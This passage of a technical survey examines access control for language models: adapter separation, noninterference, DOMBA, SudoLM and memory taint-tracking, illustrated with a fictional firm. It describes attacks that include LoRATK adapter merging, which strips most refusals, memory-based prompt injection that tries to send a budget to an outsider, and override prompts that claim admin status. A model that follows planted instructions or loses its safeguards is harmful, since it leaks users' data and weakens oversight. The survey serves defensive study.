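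The design added at most 1.9 per cent to the time needed to produce an answer. That figure is for three experts running in parallel on three processors, so the amount of computation increased much more than the waiting time. The gate also read 10,000 tokens by default before choosing in the accuracy tests, but only 100 in the speed tests. Many communities were recognisable from 128 tokens, though a few needed about 8,000. A one-line question from Ben would give the gate far less text to read.

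GPT-2 (2019) and OPT (2022) are now outdated, but the security argument applies equally to newer models because it concerns which data can reach which parameters. The perplexity figures may not hold for newer models, because a current base model already contains much of the knowledge these experts added. Perplexity on Reddit comments is also a poor guide to whether an assistant can answer a question about a budget.

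### Which parameters ran, and what the answer depends on

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of serving people with access to several domains. It uses adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both much larger than GPT-2.

*Activate* trains one adapter per domain and switches on those the user is allowed to use, averaging their effects inside the model. It suits users with a single domain, but performance collapsed when more than two adapters were active. *Merge* combines the adapters' parameters in advance for each combination of domains that some user can access. This was more robust, but quality still fell as more adapters were merged. *Union* trains a new adapter on the pooled documents of each combination. It performed best but required the most training, since the same documents go into many adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations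 to need far fewer than 2^m adapters, however. The example firm would need three, one for Finance, one for HR, and one for both, which Asha would use.

They call a response *relevant* to a user's domains if the model generated it with parameters trained on those domains' data, plus any parameters that belong to no domain. They consider an access control mechanism correct if every response is relevant to the domains of the user who receives it. Firms can check this easily, because the software can log which adapter files it loads for each question. Noninterference is harder to check, because it depends on what the answer would have been if the forbidden documents had been different.

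A system can pass one test and fail the other. With the clustered gate, every expert that Ben's question activates comes from his own domains, so the response is relevant, but HR's files still affect which experts are activated. The same can happen before deployment if an engineer trains five versions of the Finance adapter and keeps the one that works best alongside the HR adapter. Only Finance documents changed that version's parameters, but the HR files influenced which version was kept. Conversely, a system that loaded the HR adapter for Ben and multiplied its effect by zero would satisfy noninterference but fail the test of relevance.

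For the three designs in *Permissioned LLMs*, the two tests should agree, provided the base model and training settings are also free of restricted data. The software looks up each domain's adapter in a fixed table, so the contents of documents don't affect the choice. A firm that uses a more sophisticated selection method should apply noninterference to the whole system, including the selector, and use the log of adapters to check the software.

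### What the gap between two readers measures

Jayaraman and colleagues also propose an audit of the running system. An auditor poses as a user with access to a domain and asks a question drawn from its data, then asks the same question as a user without access. The difference between the two responses' scores is the *access advantage*, and the system passes if this advantage exceeds a chosen threshold.

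One version, the Utility Gap Index, compares answer quality. The largest gaps, about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the researchers divided into ten topics. Gaps were smaller when the researchers scored answers for similar meaning instead of exact wording, because the domains share content.

A large gap shows that the right adapter is useful (the condition called "use" in the discussion of the all-staff model), but not that the other reader learned nothing. Suppose the HR adapter answers 90 per cent of HR questions correctly and Ben's version of the assistant answers 40 per cent. If a model that had never seen the HR files would also get 40 per cent, nothing has leaked. If it would get 10 per cent, the other 30 points came from the HR files. The gap is 0.50 in both cases. The index also ignores the gap's sign, so it would rise if Ben's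 version answered HR questions better than HR's own adapter. To detect a leak, an auditor should compare Ben's answers with those of a model trained without the HR files.

The other version, the Domain Distinguishability Index, uses membership inference. With one domain's adapter active, an attack tries to tell that domain's training texts from another domain's. The score can be the attack's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Jayaraman and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of strong separation between domains, but *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) treats it as leakage. *PermDoRA* reports a score of about 0.61 for merged adapters on the same two base models, and concludes that "modular composition does not provide strong privacy guarantees".

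Whether the score indicates a problem depends on who is using the adapter. It is usually harmless if Ben can tell that the Finance adapter was trained on a particular budget, since he is allowed to read the budget anyway. It would matter if he could tell that an HR letter was used in training, with access to only the base model and the Finance adapter. Auditors should therefore run the attack on documents that a reader is not allowed to see, using the configuration that reader gets, and compare the score with that of a model trained without those documents.

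### Selectors that have seen every domain

Several other designs keep the adapters separate but share the component that chooses between them. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains an adapter for each access group, splitting large groups further. It converts sample texts from every group into vectors and computes a projection that best separates the groups. A statistical model fitted to the projected vectors ranks the adapters for each question, and the software then excludes those the user may not use.

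This has the same flaw as the clustered gate. The projection separates all the groups at once, so a change in HR's samples could tilt the axes and change the order of Ben's permitted adapters. The firm could avoid this by fitting the selector to public text, or by fitting a separate one for each access policy.

With 21 websites standing in for access groups, Fleshman and colleagues measured perplexity on the second half of documents from the training data:

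| Base model | With access to the right adapter | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

In the right-hand column, a user without access got the best-ranked adapter from another website. An unsuitable adapter can make a model perform worse than it would with no adapter, so Gemma's 68.0 may reflect damage from the wrong adapter as well as the effect of withholding the right one.

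AC-LoRA, which *Permit* cites, also uses a separate adapter for each domain on top of a shared base model. Whether such a design meets noninterference depends on its selector as well as its adapters.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates the selector too. It is designed to let organisations contribute to one model without handing over their data. Each owner receives a frozen public model with seven billion parameters and trains its own expert, which is much larger than an adapter, alongside it. The owner also trains a row of numbers for the router, the selector that decides how much each expert contributes. The router gives expert i the score r_i · x, where r_i is the expert's row and x represents the current token, and the experts with the highest scores process the token. Each row comes only from its owner's data, so if the firm leaves out the HR expert and its row before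 the router runs, the remaining scores don't depend on the HR files.

An optional last step undoes this. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developers then adjust all the router's rows together on those documents. Although the documents are public, private data determines which ones are selected. If HR's files shifted from pensions to redundancies, the selection would shift too, and so could the rows that Ben's questions use. Skipping the step lowers performance only slightly. Across a wide range of tests, the model with eight experts averaged 51.3 without it and 52.4 with it, while the public model alone averaged 42.4.

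Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone using an expert could extract its training data. They gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many documents the models could largely complete. The rate was 0.1 per cent for a model trained without the documents, 1.6 per cent for the mathematics expert alone and 0.7 per cent for the combined model. Separation protects a domain's data from people who never receive its expert, but people who do receive it may be able to extract some of that data. Shi and colleagues recommend training with differential privacy if an owner's data is sensitive.

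Storing each domain's documents separately does not keep the domains separate if their adapters are merged. In *LoRAccord* (2026), each organisation keeps its data and shares an adapter, but a central party merges the adapters into one for all tasks. In the firm, that merged adapter would carry the label {Finance, HR}, and only Asha could use it.

### Questions that span two domains

*SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) is a demanding test of whether separately trained adapters can be combined. Its model translates questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. Each database is a separate silo, even its column names are secret, and some questions need columns from two or three databases at once. Each silo has its own adapter, trained on Llama-2-7B. When a user has access to several silos, the system runs each of their adapters separately and gives every possible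 next token the highest score from any of them. This method assumes that usually one adapter fits the subject and makes confident predictions, while the others are uncertain.

They measured how many edits would turn each query into the correct one, relative to its length. Their method averaged 0.21, compared with 0.78 and 1.88 for two earlier ways of adding adapters together. It also beat a single adapter trained on all the silos, which averaged 0.35. However, their method still averaged between 0.2 and 0.4 on questions that spanned silos, and a query with one wrong condition usually returns the wrong records.

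The comparison models show why this is difficult. The adapter trained on all the silos, but on no questions that combined them, answered at most 1.7 per cent of combined questions correctly. An adapter that was also trained on combined questions answered at least 98 per cent correctly. So pooling the data, as *Union* does, may not be enough for Asha. She might need an adapter trained on examples that use the cuts and the budget together, and those examples would carry both labels.

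Alabdulkareem and colleagues point out that the choice of adapters should also depend on who will read the text. If Asha asks the assistant to draft a message to Ben, it should load only the adapters that both of them may use. Otherwise the draft could contain HR information that Ben may not see, even though Asha may use every adapter that produced it.

Merging adapters often works badly, and *PermDoRA* tested whether this is because their changes to the weights point in overlapping directions. A merging method that accounted for direction did no better than simple averaging. But all the merged models answered only about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, so the test had little chance of showing that one method was better.

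The designs differ in what they isolate and what they share:

| Design | What each domain has to itself | What domains share | Does it meet noninterference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | Adapter and domain vector | Public base; clusters, if used | Yes, except with the clustered gate |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | Adapter for each domain or permitted combination | Public base and a fixed table | Yes |
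| Alabdulkareem and colleagues | Adapter | Public base and a fixed rule for combining scores | Yes |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Adapter | Public base and a selector fitted to every group | Not strictly, because of the selector |
| Shi and colleagues | Expert and router row | Public base; jointly tuned router, if used | Yes, without the joint tuning |

The verdicts assume that the base model really is public and that every document has the right label.

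### Larger models and missing labels

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested separation on models with 50 million to five billion parameters. The restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They trained a base model without these subjects and added an adapter for each. They compared the results with separate models, each trained from scratch on only the permitted data, which is the safest and most expensive approach. At every size, the model with the virology adapter closely matched a model trained on general text and virology. On subjects it had not learned, it fell further behind a model trained on everything as size increased. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

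Combining adapters was again the weak point. With all four switched on, performance fell in every subject, including virology.

Roland and colleagues propose a different method, GRAM, which trains the general model and a small module for each restricted subject at the same time. The modules can work together without this loss. But in the main experiment, half of the training steps on restricted text also updated the shared parameters. Removing a module therefore can't remove all of its subject's influence, so the method violates noninterference by design.

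GRAM nevertheless did better than adapters and data filtering when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training data and measured how much the models learned about subjects they were supposed to lack. A score of 1 means a model learned as much as one trained on everything, and 0.6 means it learned as much as that model had after 60 per cent of its training. Adapters and data filtering both scored 0.85, while GRAM scored 0.60. The first two methods treat unlabelled text as general material, so they trained the base model on restricted text that had no label. GRAM trains on unlabelled text with every module active, and the researchers suspect that a module already trained on a subject absorbs most of what the model learns about it from that text.

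Separate adapters give Ben a guarantee that GRAM can't, provided the firm's labels are complete. If half of the HR files have lost their labels, those files go into the base model that everyone uses, and the guarantee no longer covers them. GRAM may leak less in that case, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular file is protected.

### Permitted adapters that nobody should trust

None of these access checks tests whether an adapter is trustworthy. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of LoRATK, an attack that merges a malicious adapter with an ordinary one. The two adapters change different parts of the model, so they barely interfere with each other. The model refused 98 to 99 per cent of a set of harmful requests before the merger and 9 to 10 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy on the ordinary task changed by about one percentage point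 or less, so a test of usefulness would not have revealed the attack.

Changing the merging method may not help. *RogueMerge* (2026) tested another attack on six merging algorithms and explains that all of them preserve the parameters the attack relies on. Combining outputs is also vulnerable, because under the rule in *SecureLLM*, a malicious adapter could force a word into an answer by scoring it higher than any other adapter scores any word.

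In the firm, an adapter a consultant supplied for the Finance domain could corrupt a payment instruction, much as the supplier's brochure could, even while the HR label remained intact. Each adapter therefore also needs an integrity label, and any combination of adapters is only as trustworthy as its least trusted member.

The shared base model also needs protection. The attacker in *MineGrad* (2026) tampers with the base model and the adapters before training, then reconstructs private training data from the gradients. This mainly threatens organisations that train separately and send their updates to someone else. A firm that trains its adapters itself and keeps the gradients private is less exposed, but should still check where its base model came from.

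### Whether the partition is practical

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing parameters by permission is impractical because knowledge reserved for some users is almost impossible to separate cleanly from general ability. This is a strong objection to dividing a model after it has trained on everything, but it matters less if the restricted data never enters the shared weights. Some knowledge will then be duplicated, since the Finance and HR adapters may each have to learn the firm's abbreviations. This wastes storage but doesn't leak any information.

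*Permit* objects that fixed partitions scale poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. With one adapter per domain, a new role needs no new adapter if it only combines existing domains. Fine-grained permissions are harder to handle. If HR shares three of its files with one extra person, those files become a new domain with almost no training data. A firm with a few stable departments can tolerate this, but one where employees share individual files could end up with thousands of tiny domains, most too small to produce a useful adapter.

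Another option is to train adapters for different levels of disclosure. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system with one adapter that reveals everything, another that masks personal details and a third that applies differential privacy. The user's key determines which adapter is used. This needs fewer adapters when many people are allowed to see the same records in different degrees of detail. But if the masking adapter was trained on HR's records, giving Ben access to it declassifies information from those records, and whether that is safe depends on what the masking left in.

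## One model trained on everything but limited in what it reveals

With separate adapters, Ben's answers can't depend on the HR files, but he gets no benefit from anything harmless in them, such as the wording of HR's standard letters. Other designs let restricted documents shape parameters or predictions that all readers share, then add a mechanism to limit what each reader sees. Under the join, everything such a system produces carries the label {Finance, HR}. The mechanism therefore acts as a declassifier, and the firm has to decide whether to trust it enough to show Ben the results.

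### Two models that have to agree

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) splits a company's access levels (groups of documents with the same permissions) into two halves and fine-tunes one copy of a base model on each. Both copies predict each token of an answer, and a combination rule suppresses tokens to which only one copy gives a high probability. If the planned closure of the Leeds office appears only in HR's files, only one copy will have been trained on it. For Ben, the firm would also fine-tune the HR copy on the Finance documents, so that both copies can predict what he is allowed to read.

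The rule works with relative probabilities. If p₁(t) is the first copy's probability for token t, and G₁ is the geometric mean of its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, then

r₁(t) = p₁(t) / G₁

and similarly for the second copy. The system takes the smaller of the two values for each token and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(t) = min(r₁(t), r₂(t)) / Σ min(r₁(u), r₂(u)), summed over all tokens u

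Suppose only ten words, all names of offices, can follow "The office closing in March is". The copy trained on HR's files strongly predicts Leeds, while the other copy gives all ten about the same probability.

| Next word | HR copy: probability | HR copy: relative | Other copy: probability | Other copy: relative | Smaller relative value | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.91 | 57.96 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 14.9% |
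| Each of the other nine | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.64 | 9.5% |

An ordinary average of the probabilities would have given Leeds 50.5 per cent. Taking the smaller raw probability would have been slightly worse, at 52.6 per cent, because the HR copy assigns Leeds such a high probability that little is left for the other offices. Dividing by the geometric mean corrects most of this distortion.

The HR files still affect the output, since Leeds gets 14.9 per cent when a model without them would give it 10. Rewriting those files would change Ben's distribution, so the design violates noninterference. The excess shrinks as the number of possible words grows. With 1,000 words and the same 0.91 for Leeds, the combined probability would be less than 1 per cent above its original value. But a large vocabulary helps less if HR's files change the predictions for many words at once, which they may.

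Segal and colleagues define a token's *exposure* as the ratio between its relative probabilities in two models. In the example, Leeds has an exposure of 58 in the HR copy and 1.5 in the combination, both measured against the copy without HR's files. They prove that the combination's exposure over either copy never exceeds the square root of the average factor by which the two copies' relative probabilities differ, and that no other way of combining the copies can guarantee a lower limit. Unlike ε in differential privacy, this limit varies between prompts, and nobody can set it before training.

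### How well the combination works

The researchers tested the design on reviews of 50 films and recipes for ten kinds of dish, treating each film or dish as an access level. They used OpenAI's first GPT model, which has 117 million parameters, because its training data contained little about either subject. These are the results for films after two passes through the data:

| Method | Perplexity for permitted readers | Secret-guessing attack (chance is 0.5) | Canary score (ideal is 1) |
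|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 41.55 | 0.83 | 28.03 |
| Ordinary average of two copies | 43.55 | 0.82 | 23.88 |
| DOMBA | 42.48 | 0.62 | 2.44 |
| A separate model for each film | 54.18 | – | – |

The attack used the probabilities of names to try to distinguish a film's cast members from other people. The canaries were phrases of seven random words, each repeated 30 times in the training data. In the model trained on everything, about one in 270 million phrases of the same length was more likely than the typical canary, compared with about 18 per cent of phrases with DOMBA. The highest exposure in any DOMBA run was 4.69, compared with 13 billion for the ordinary average.

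DOMBA therefore kept nearly all the benefit of the restricted data and greatly reduced the leakage, although the attack still did better than chance. The separate models are a weak comparison because each learned from only a few hundred reviews. A company with thousands of documents per department would probably lose less by training a separate model for each department. DOMBA also has to run two models for every answer.

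Its main weakness is the assumption that the two halves share no secrets. HR's files may name the Leeds office, and a Finance budget may record the savings from closing it. If the two departments fall into different halves, both copies will predict Leeds, and the rule will let someone in Sales see the secret. Putting HR and Finance in the same half would prevent this. But if Legal shares secrets with HR, and Sales with Finance, all four have to go in the same half. Segal and colleagues assume that most organisations can divide their departments so that the halves share no secrets, and leave testing this to future work.

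The rule also offers some protection for integrity. If an outsider plants a false account number in one half's documents, the copy trained on the other half assigns that number a low probability, so it is unlikely to appear in a payment instruction. But the poisoned copy could block the correct number by assigning it a low probability.

### A credential in the prompt

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a single model to answer restricted questions only when the prompt contains a secret key. The key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. It works like the backdoor trigger in Che and colleagues' attack, which hid a secret behind a phrase, but here the developer installs the trigger as a defence.

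For each restricted question, the training data pairs a full answer with a refusal. The preferred response is the full answer if the key is present and the refusal if it is absent. For public questions, the preferred response is always the answer. If y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ the other one, f the model in training and f₀ the model at the start, training reduces

−log σ( β log [f(y₊)/f₀(y₊)] − β log [f(y₋)/f₀(y₋)] )

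where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the other.

One test restricted medical questions from an online forum. Another used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and restricted the information about 20 of them. Since no model could have learned about these authors beforehand, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models to memorise all the facts, then taught them when to refuse. With the key, Llama-3-8B's answers about the restricted authors matched the reference answers almost as closely as they did after ordinary fine-tuning (0.976 against 0.983 on a measure of overlapping words).

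Its accuracy at deciding whether to answer was 99.8 per cent on the medical test and 94.8 per cent on TOFU. The TOFU score is only 3.9 points higher than the 90.9 per cent a model would get by answering everything. The published scores are consistent with a test of 3,600 public questions and 400 restricted ones, with each restricted question asked once with the key and once without. On that basis, Llama-3-8B answered about 43 of the 400 restricted questions when it had no key, Llama-2-7B about 69, and Llama-2-13B about five.

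The researchers also tried 30 wrong keys of three different lengths and report that the models refused every restricted question. This is hard to reconcile with the models' answers when given no key, but it suggests that guessing a key is impractical. Stealing the key is easier, and anyone who obtains it gets the same access because it isn't tied to a person. SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access, so the firm would need to extend it to distinguish Finance from HR, and would have to train the model again if the key leaked.

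Software could check Asha's identity and insert the key for her, thereby acting as a reference monitor for the key. The model would still decide which questions count as restricted, and no outside component would check that decision.

### Changing the model's internal state

*Permit* addresses a slightly different problem. The restricted information is in the prompt, for example in a medical record that the assistant has just opened, and the method tries to control how much of it reaches the answer. The model's weights stay fixed. At one layer, the software takes the hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the text so far, and adjusts it according to the user's permission:

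1. Reduce h to 32 numbers, z = Rh, where training has chosen R to pick out the directions most relevant to permissions.
2. Apply the adjustment for this permission level, z′ = Wz + b.
3. Return half of the change to the hidden state, h′ = h + 0.5 Rᵀ(z′ − z).

Training fits R, W and b to sample answers that comply with each permission. Such a small adjustment can work because permissions affect the hidden state in a few consistent directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation that different permission instructions caused.

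The researchers tested four permission levels on medical-system records held out of training. They counted a leak whenever an answer contained text from a forbidden field. F1 measures how completely and accurately the answers gave the permitted information, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: leaks | Llama-3.1-8B: F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: leaks | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
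| Permission rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| *Permit* | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

When the prompts told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore its rules or to pretend that the user was an administrator, the leak rate rose to 1 per cent, compared with 14 per cent when the rules were only in the prompt. But a matching test would miss an answer that described a 35-year-old patient as "in her mid-thirties". The paper offers no formal guarantee and recommends adding the method to existing access controls.

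Software can often solve this more simply by deleting forbidden details before the model reads the record, so the answer can't depend on them. This works when the record has separate fields for name, age and address. Adjusting the hidden state is more useful when sensitive and permitted details share a paragraph and software can't reliably separate them.

### Steering what labelled text can change

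A developer can also try to control where a model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) attaches a mask to each piece of training text. The mask multiplies the text's gradient at chosen points in the network, where a multiplier of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged and 0 blocks it. The developer can then confine most of the changes from training on an HR letter to a region set aside for HR, and delete that region from the version Ben uses.

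They tried this with virology on a model with 700 million parameters, routing just 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the region damaged the whole model, so they repaired it by training it on some ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two examples. Its loss remained 0.182 higher than before on virology texts, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement barely changed the result, so the region had absorbed more of the subject than the routed words alone.

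*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It divides the weights into a shared part and a restricted part, and handles text differently depending on its label.

| Training text | While predicting | While updating |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | Both parts active | Only the restricted part changes |
| Labelled as permitted | Restricted part switched off | Only the shared part changes |
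| Unlabelled | Both parts active | Both parts change |

After training, the developer sets the restricted part to zero for readers without permission.

Restricted text doesn't update the shared part directly, but it can still influence the shared part. Unlabelled text runs through both parts, so its updates to the shared weights depend on what the HR part has already learned from restricted text. This happens even if every unlabelled document is harmless. In the main experiments, 75 to 90 per cent of the permitted text was unlabelled. To prevent this, the firm would have to label all its permitted documents and switch off the HR part when training on them.

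### When some labels are missing

Handling unlabelled text this way has a large advantage when some of it is restricted. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the restricted material. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the restricted part of the model, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This ratio stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, whereas with filtering it would have been 100 per cent.

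Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*, and Roland and colleagues suspect that it also explains GRAM's results with missing labels. Once the restricted part can predict Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text leaves fewer errors for the shared part to learn from. Gradient measurements support this explanation, since Spanish text changed the restricted part much more than English text did, even with no mask.

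The result is an average over a whole language, and a language is easy to recognise. If someone in HR saves the list of cuts as an unlabelled document that looks like an ordinary project plan, the HR part of the model may not recognise it, and the shared part could learn the whole list.

The strongest separation also worked badly for permitted readers. In an experiment on Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject, the complete model was no better at biology than an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less compute. Asha would therefore get little from the HR files, so the design would do poorly on the condition of use. Looser masking cut the shortfall to 30 per cent, but the version with biology deleted then retained slightly more biology than a model trained on filtered data.

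### Refusal and dependence

SudoLM's test on invented authors shows most clearly why a refusal doesn't establish that a label has survived. The researchers had just trained the facts into the weights, so the model depended on them whether or not it stated them. A user without the key could also ask about all 200 authors and use the refusals to work out which 20 were restricted.

Further training can also bring back what a model has learned to withhold. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues took a finished model and trained it to be uncertain about certain topics. On their scale, where 1 means knowing as much as a model trained on everything, it scored 0.84 on those topics. A short round of fine-tuning on them raised the score to 0.98. Models that had never seen the topics rose only from 0.78 to 0.87. Selective gradient masking resists fine-tuning better. The Wikipedia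 model needed 350 steps to recover its knowledge of biology, the same as a model trained without biology or related subjects, while one that had unlearned biology after training needed only 50.

Passing a test on known questions can't establish noninterference, which covers every question Ben could ask and every possible version of the HR files. *Permit* sets aside roughly 300 questions at each permission level, and even finding no leaks in 300 attempts is compatible with a true leak rate of about 1 per cent. A larger test would reduce that uncertainty, but it would still detect only forbidden strings and miss leaks like the advice about Ben's lease.

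Supporters of these designs can reply that strict separation discards much useful and harmless knowledge, and that many organisations mainly fear the disclosure of exact details. If a hospital wants to stop receptionists from seeing patients' ID numbers, a low measured rate of copying addresses that harm directly, and the hospital may reasonably accept the remaining risk in return for better answers. The reply is much less convincing for HR's list of cuts, because a single hint could tell Ben whether his own team is on it. HR should keep the list out of any parameters that his answers use.

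## Labels attached to stored memory entries

The firm could store the list of cuts as memory entries instead of training on it. Each entry is a separate item in a database, so software can store a label with the text and check the label before the text reaches the model. One filter can then withhold HR's entries from Ben. If the labels are right and the filter runs before the search, he gets the same answers as if those entries had never existed. To ensure the same result with fine-tuning, the firm would have to train another model without the list.

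When the software copies a memory entry into the context window, the entry is no longer separate from everything else there. Whatever the model then writes needs the join of all the labels in the window, just as fine-tuned weights need the join of all the labels on their training data. But the next session can start with an empty window, so labels can survive in memory if the software tracks them during a session, saves them with whatever it stores and restores them on retrieval.

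### Tracking labels within a session

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that tracks labels while an assistant works. Each message and tool result has a label that lists its permitted readers and marks it as trusted or untrusted. Anything the model derives from several items takes the join of their labels, so only readers permitted for every item may read it, and it is untrusted if any item is.

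The system is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the assistant will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. Software wrapped around each tool labels data as the tool reads it. A policy engine outside the model checks every tool call. It permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted content. It permits a message only if all the recipients are allowed to read its contents.

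In a simple version of this scheme, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the assistant cannot take any consequential action after reading it. FIDES avoids this by hiding text from the model. When a tool returns something more restricted than the conversation so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If Asha asks the assistant to forward a supplier's message to Ben, the model writes a command that names the variable, and the software fills in the text. The decision to send remains trusted because the model has not read the untrusted text.

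The model can also call a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the hidden text or extract something from it. The output goes into another variable with the combined label. If the first model reads a variable's contents, the conversation takes on that variable's label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Without policy checks, an ordinary assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks, excluding cases the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES carried out 21 without the checks, so hiding text was not enough by itself. With the checks on, neither carried out any. The table gives the percentage of users' tasks that each version completed without an attack.

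| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where most of the tools were allowed to act on untrusted content anyway. On average, FIDES outperformed the ordinary assistant with checks by 8 percentage points, and by 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

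FIDES provides a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It restricts where data can go, but someone who sees which tools the assistant uses may still infer secrets from its choices. For example, if the assistant skips a routine room booking because Ben's team is on the HR list, the missing booking is a clue, and the software has no tool call to check. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because the assistant could no longer use tools with publicly visible effects after reading anything secret.

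### What happens if the labels aren't saved

FIDES keeps its variables and labels in the planner's working memory. If the firm's software saves the text of a conversation but discards the labels, it can't recover them from the text later, because a line such as "The supplier's new account ends in 4471" doesn't show whether Asha typed it or an outsider emailed it.

The next session may then treat the text as more trustworthy than before. Piet and colleagues point out that software typically puts retrieved memories into the system prompt, which models learn to trust more than tool output. FIDES treats system messages as trusted and public by default. If nobody had saved an entry's label, untrusted text from an email or a confidential line from an HR file would therefore come back as trusted and public, without anyone having authorised the increase in trust or the declassification.

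The software could instead give every unlabelled entry the most restrictive label. This would be safe, but the assistant would soon be unable to act on anything in its memory. Programs in Biba's model have a similar problem, because their integrity level drops to that of the least trusted data they have read.

### Saving taint with each entry

Piet and colleagues tested a rule that saves one of two labels, tainted or untainted, with each entry. They applied it to the email assistant with four kinds of memory described earlier:

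1. Every session starts untainted. It becomes tainted when the assistant reads or searches the inbox, or retrieves a tainted entry.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new entry takes the session's label at the moment the software writes it.
4. While a session is tainted, the software blocks every attempt to send, reply to or forward an email.

Suppose on Monday Asha asks the assistant to read her new mail. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction to pass on whatever she later says about money. Reading the inbox taints the session, so when the memory software saves text containing the instruction, it marks the entry as tainted.

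On Thursday, Asha starts a new session and asks for help with a budget. The session becomes tainted when the search returns Monday's entry. The model may follow the instruction in that entry and try to email the budget to the outsider, but the software blocks the email and returns an error, and the assistant continues with Asha's question. If the search had not returned the entry, the assistant could have sent email, but it would not have seen the instruction.

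Suppose, for contradiction, that the stored instruction causes an email to leave on Thursday. The software sends email only from an untainted session, so Thursday's session must be untainted. But the instruction can affect the model only if the session has retrieved the entry containing it. The software wrote that entry after the assistant had read the inbox, so the entry is tainted, and retrieving it taints Thursday's session, which is a contradiction.

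These steps don't depend on how the model behaves or how persuasive the instruction is, but they do require a complete list of the tools that can bring in outside text. If Asha pastes a paragraph from a supplier's brochure into the conversation, no listed tool has run, so the session is still labeled untainted.

Piet and colleagues call the result noninterference, but it is narrower than the condition defined earlier for a memory store. An outsider's email can still change what the assistant tells Asha, and she may act on it. The rule also doesn't cover deletions. Suppose an email leads the assistant to delete an untainted note, "Copy Ben on all supplier payments". In the next session, the assistant reads nothing tainted, so it can still send messages, but it doesn't copy Ben. To prevent this, the software would have to treat a deletion as a write and leave a tainted marker where the note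 had been.

The rule tracks only whether content came from an untrusted source, so it does not cover confidentiality labels. In an untainted session, the assistant could still send HR information to Ben by mistake. Costa and colleagues suggest that disclosures in a trusted context can be assumed intentional, but acknowledge that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls.

### How the rule compares with simpler defences

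Piet and colleagues placed 100 harmless sessions between the outsider's email and the conversation meant to trigger the attack. They compared the two-label rule with three other defences. One saves only what the user typed, another saves nothing once a session has read the inbox, and the third limits each entry to 80 characters. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the second is for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. A dash means the defence doesn't apply.

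| Defence | List of notes | Extracted facts | Text chunks | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 15 | 80 / 85 | 85 / 80 | 100 / 60 |
| Save only the user's messages | – | 10 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 85 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 30 / 15 | – |
| Two-label rule | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

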